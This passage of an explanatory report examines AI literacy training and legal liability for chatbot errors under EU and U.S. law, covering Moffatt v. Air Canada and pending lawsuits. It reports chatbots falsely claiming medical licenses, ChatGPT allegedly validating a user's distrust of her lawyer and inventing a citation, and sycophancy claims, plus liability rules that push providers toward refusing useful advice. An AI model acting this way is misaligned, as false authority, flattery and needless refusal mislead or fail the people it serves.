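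Timing is another difference. The Estonian students, the LLMimic users and the people who read the political notice all took the test within minutes of the lesson, while it was fresh and they may have guessed its purpose. The French pupils took theirs two days later. A real user might need the lesson a year later, while looking after a sick child late at night.

Longer studies provide little evidence that the benefits last. *Integrating generative AI into physiotherapy education* evaluated learning activities spread over three semesters. It compared first-semester students before the training with third-semester students after it, without linking the two groups. Other coursework could therefore explain any difference in their literacy.

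Regular use of a chatbot does not necessarily teach people to judge claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged claims more accurately while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy on claims they judged alone afterward declined over the four-week study.

The results also depend on whether researchers count the right answers that people reject. Orchinik and Rand measured how far opinions moved, and Fan and colleagues measured whether people gave in, so a participant who became suspicious of everything would have looked like a success in both trials. Puppart and Aru counted both the wrong answers people accepted and the right answers they rejected, and found that training made people reject more right answers.

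As with generic warnings, the more accurate the chatbot is, the more right answers the lesson leads people to reject. Suppose people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time. For every 100 answers, the Estonian lesson would stop them from accepting 0.7 wrong ones and make them reject about 16 more right ones. The lesson would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, and people who doubt an answer at home can look it up instead of rejecting it. It still suggests that lessons should also cover what chatbots do well, as Puppart and Aru recommend.

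### The training duty in the EU AI Act

European law requires some organizations to provide training. Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them. Both must take measures to develop AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use the systems on their behalf, such as contractors. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the duty covers organizations of every size and sector and includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

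This duty does not cover ordinary consumers. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, and a customer does not use a chatbot on the provider's behalf. If a housing charity's advisers use a chatbot at work, the charity has to support their training. If a tenant uses the same chatbot at home to ask about a lease, Article 4 gives the tenant no right to training from the charity or the company that makes the chatbot. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons", and organizations must consider the people on whom they will use a system when they plan training, but they don't have to train those people.

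The EU weakened its AI literacy requirement in 2026. The original text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required organizations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy." Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that a November 2025 proposal would have replaced the requirement with encouragement. Lawmakers instead kept a requirement to "support the development of AI literacy" and added that organizations need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the change took effect on July 27, 2026.

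The law sets no format, length or test for the training. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping records and regularly evaluating whether the measures achieve their aims, but it lists self-study programs among the acceptable options. An employer could therefore comply with a short online course without finding out whether staff catch more errors afterward. A more useful evaluation would give staff a mix of right and wrong answers from their own field some weeks after the training, and count both the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject.

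Some consumers may benefit indirectly, because an employee who learns at work to look up a chatbot's citations can do the same at home. People who are retired or out of work are less likely to benefit even in this way.

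## Who is legally responsible for foreseeable misuse

Product safety lawyers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for cases where people use a product in a way its maker didn't intend but could predict. For example, people often stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a court may expect a chair to hold a standing adult. Someone who used the chair to prop up a car would have a much weaker claim.

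The EU AI Act similarly defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from an AI system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

OpenAI's terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet ChatGPT answers medical questions. A parent who asks it for a child's dose goes against those terms. OpenAI could hardly call this unforeseeable, since its own analysis found that millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every day. It also invites users to connect their medical records, so a court might decide that some health questions are an intended use rather than misuse.

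Providers aren't liable for misuse just because it was foreseeable. The AI Act requires them to assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse only for high-risk systems, such as software for emergency patient triage. General chatbots usually aren't in that category. Lawmakers also postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, so those duties did not yet apply that December. The Act gives injured users no right to compensation, so they have to rely on other laws.

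### A company's answers about its own business

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied for a partial refund and didn't get one.

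Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, treating the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The table compares the case with a hypothetical claim against a general chatbot.

| What the claimant must show | Air Canada's chatbot | A general chatbot asked about symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Yes, as a business serving a customer | Arguable, because the provider disclaims medical advice |
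| The statement was untrue or misleading | Yes, it contradicted the airline's policy | Sometimes unclear, because doctors may disagree |
| The company was negligent | Yes, it took too little care over accuracy | The claimant needs evidence of a reasonable precaution that the provider skipped |
| The claimant reasonably relied on it | Yes | The provider will point to its terms and warnings |
| Reliance caused a loss | Yes, the difference in fares | Often hard to prove, because the illness might have run the same course |

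Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. (The decision adds up both the ticket prices and the reduced fares wrongly, by $10 each, so Moffatt apparently got $20 too little.)

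*Moffatt v. Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024), a commentary on the case, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision is most useful to people who ask a bank's, airline's or landlord's chatbot about that company's own rules, because the company knows the right answer and can check the chatbot against it. OpenAI has no comparable set of right answers for every symptom or lease that people ask about.

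Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosing possible errors gives organizations limited legal protection, but it supports this only weakly. The decision mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong, and Air Canada lost its argument about contract terms because it never supplied them. A small claims decision also doesn't bind higher courts, so another judge could accept a well-drafted disclaimer.

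### When a chatbot is a defective product

Under product liability, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly includes software among products, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software that runs as an online service among those covered. Free products are also covered if a company supplies them as part of its business.

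The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, so as of early December nobody can use it yet. The 1985 directive still covers older products. ChatGPT was released in 2022, so courts may have to decide whether a new model makes it a new product.

Only certain kinds of damage qualify. The table applies the rules to harms like those described earlier.

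| Harm | Does the new directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Poisoning after following advice about food | Yes, as personal injury |
| A tax penalty or a lost court case | No, because it is purely a financial loss |
| An AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if nobody used them professionally |
| An application exposes patients' notes | Generally no, because a leak doesn't destroy or corrupt the data |

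People with other losses may still have claims under national law, such as a data protection claim if their data is leaked. In that case, the defendant might be the physiotherapist who published the application.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, would have required courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". The final article refers only to reasonably foreseeable use. The change probably matters less than it seems, because the directive's preamble says foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances.

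It is harder to say whether a false answer is a defect in the software at all. The preamble to the EU's new product liability directive excludes information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours rather than minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the printed paper. A chatbot provider could make the same argument about a wrong dose. The injured user could reply that the software's function is to produce answers, so software that recommends a dose for a child without asking the child's weight is itself unsafe.

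An American judge made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used a companion chatbot. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app company's review of court records, reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned alleged defects in the app, such as missing age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a trial, so both points remain unresolved.

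In a claim over health advice, the claimant would therefore do better to challenge the model's design than a particular sentence it produced. For example, testers can check across thousands of conversations whether the model ever asks about other medicines.

Under the EU directive, a provider also can't use its contract terms to exclude or limit liability to an injured person. A notice beside the answer is part of how the provider presents the product, so it affects the safety users can expect, but according to the preamble, a warning alone can't make a defective product safe.

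Proving what happened would be easier than in the bromism case, where the doctors never saw the conversation. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include logs and internal tests. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, and it can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A court may reduce the award if the user was partly at fault.

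### Medical devices and intended purpose

EU and U.S. law both classify software as a medical device when its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Two products could give the same answer about chest pain, but only the one its maker promoted for diagnosis might need a regulator's review before sale. ECRI reports that general chatbots are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for health care.

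A disclaimer helps the provider more on this legal route than on the others. A statement that a chatbot is "not intended for diagnosis" is evidence of its intended purpose, even if millions of people use it to diagnose themselves. Regulators can also consider advertising and other evidence of intent, so a company can't safely disclaim diagnosis in its terms while promoting it elsewhere. These rules are mainly for regulators to enforce, and an injured patient would normally sue under another law.

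### Professional advice and false licenses

Licensing laws bar unqualified people from practicing medicine or law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an early Illinois example from 1841, when a court refused to accept a brief signed by an unlicensed agent. People may represent themselves, but a friend without a license may not do the legal work for them. It is unsettled whether a chatbot is more like the friend or a law book.

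Legal action is easier when a chatbot claims to have a professional license. In May 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* asked a court to stop Character Technologies from unlawfully practicing medicine, a claim that doesn't require the state to show that anyone was harmed. An investigator had told a character named Emilie, described as a "doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad and empty. The character offered to book an assessment, claimed to have a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times.

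*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, in which chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania license numbers.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from using terms or design features that falsely imply that a licensed professional is providing care. The law firm Dechert lists three mental health care laws, Nevada's AB406, Illinois's HB1806 and Tennessee's SB1580, as narrower than a pending New York proposal.

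The New York bill, S7263, goes beyond impersonation and would make companies liable for "substantive" chatbot advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Users could sue for their actual losses, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human would be no defense. AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* lists medicine, law, dentistry, psychology and social work among the professions covered.

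The bill would apply to whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not to a developer that only licenses the technology to them. If a company built a tenants' advice service on an OpenAI model, the company could be liable and OpenAI might not be. OpenAI could still be liable for ChatGPT, which it runs itself. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and had not passed. If it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends in December, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

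### Cases without an answer yet

According to Moen, as of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. *Moffatt* concerned only a financial loss, and the defendant was an airline. The table shows the latest reported step in the main cases about harmful advice.

| Who sued whom | Subject | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | False medical license | Filed May 1, 2026; the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12 |
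| Scott Winters v. OpenAI | Advice before a pulmonary embolism | Filed July 22, 2026 |
| Nippon Life v. OpenAI | Legal filings written with ChatGPT | Motion to dismiss pending on October 9, 2026 |
| Eight U.S. states v. OpenAI | Consumer protection, including medical advice | Filed October 14, 2026 |
| Bowen Wan's parents v. OpenAI | Schedule for reducing an epilepsy drug | Filed in late October 2026 |

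According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorized practice of medicine. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* cites a description of the suit as the first known attempt to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that an earlier suit over an overdose accused ChatGPT of practicing medicine without a license by recommending drug doses.

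Winters' lawyers argue that OpenAI could foresee his reliance. According to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT's response to his question about a numb thigh in October 2024 included advice to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 it produced an interpretation of a prostate test without that advice, along with an offer to help develop a treatment plan. In the complaint, his lawyers allege that disclaimers became rarer as conversations grew longer. They also point out that OpenAI had listed emotional overreliance as a risk in its GPT-4o safety document before Winters fell ill. If these claims are true, they are good evidence that the company could foresee the misuse. Winters must still prove that the advice caused his injury, which is difficult because some clots may have formed before he followed it.

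The insurer that claims injury in *Nippon Life* never used the chatbot. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. According to the insurer, she asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, it answered yes, and she dismissed her lawyers. ChatGPT then allegedly wrote more than 60 filings for her, one with an invented citation. Kalish reports that the insurer is suing for interference with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and unlicensed legal practice.

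OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that "advances access to justice" and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. These arguments seem compatible, since a law book is also useful and has no intent, though Kalish sees a contradiction between them. The insurer has a better answer, which is that a company is responsible for the tool it makes. But that is an argument for product liability, which is not among the insurer's claims.

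Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in October. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust and then abused that trust, in part by giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it is adding safeguards. Consumer protection law generally targets misleading business conduct, so the states may be able to win without proving that a particular answer caused a particular injury.

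### The safeguards each rule rewards

Companies tend to choose the cheapest way to reduce their legal risk, and this may not be the way that best protects users.

| Rule | Cheapest response | Likely effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Restrict the company's chatbot to its own checked pages | Fewer wrong answers about that company |
| EU product liability | Test likely mistakes, fix known faults and keep records | Safer design, but mainly against injury and not financial loss |
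| Medical device rules | Disclaim diagnosis and avoid promoting it | Little change if the answers stay the same |
| Bans on implying a license | Stop the chatbot from claiming credentials | Less false authority, but no better advice |
| New York's S7263 | Refuse or narrow professional advice | Fewer wrong answers and fewer useful ones |

Rules that reward changes in wording, such as added warnings, protect users least, because generic warnings do little to help people spot wrong answers. Usage policies that shift responsibility to the user have the same weakness.

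### Who should bear the loss

Supporters of liability argue that whoever can most easily prevent a loss should pay for it. A provider can have its model ask about other medicines in every relevant conversation, whereas each of its users would have to learn which drugs interact. The provider also earns money from use and can spread the cost of rare injuries across millions of customers, while an injured user has to bear it alone.

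Opponents reply that a provider that must pay for wrong answers receives almost none of the benefit of right ones. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and earns its provider 10 cents from each. The 990 right answers are worth $20 each to users, and the ten wrong ones do $1,000 of damage each.

benefit to users = (990 × $20) − (10 × $1,000) = $9,800

provider's result if it pays for all the damage = $100 − $10,000 = −$9,900

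The provider would stop answering, and users would lose a service that on the whole helped them. People who can't afford a professional would lose the most. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), an opinion article, adds that S7263 would leave courts to guess where lawful information ends and unlicensed practice begins. A cautious company would probably refuse anything near that line.

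The best reply is to make providers pay only for harm that a reasonable precaution would have prevented. In the example, suppose that asking users a question adds one cent to the cost of each answer and would prevent six of the ten injuries. A provider that asked it would spend $10, keep answering and owe nothing for the other four. Users would be $15,800 better off instead of $9,800. In Google's SymptomAI trial, structured questions produced more accurate lists of diagnoses, which suggests that such precautions exist for health. But judges see only the conversation that went wrong, and may decide in hindsight that omitting any question was unreasonable. Published testing standards would help, but there is less evidence about which precautions work for tax and legal questions.

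Opponents of liability also argue that making the provider pay treats adults as incapable of running their own lives. Adults may take free advice from a friend, knowing that the friend could be wrong, and they can check it. Bowen Wan allegedly asked how to reduce the dose of a drug without telling the doctor, which looks more like a decision than a mistake.

But people can't choose a risk without some idea of its size, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The argument that users chose the risk also doesn't apply to people who never used the chatbot, such as patients whose records an application exposed. It is strongest when the provider has disclosed a specific danger and the user goes ahead anyway.

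Reducing compensation for a user's own fault is a compromise, but courts could reduce it for the same conduct that made the provider responsible. Providers can foresee that users will believe a fluent answer without checking it, and a court might also treat this as the user's fault. A fairer test would find fault only if an ordinary person without the relevant training would have recognized the danger.
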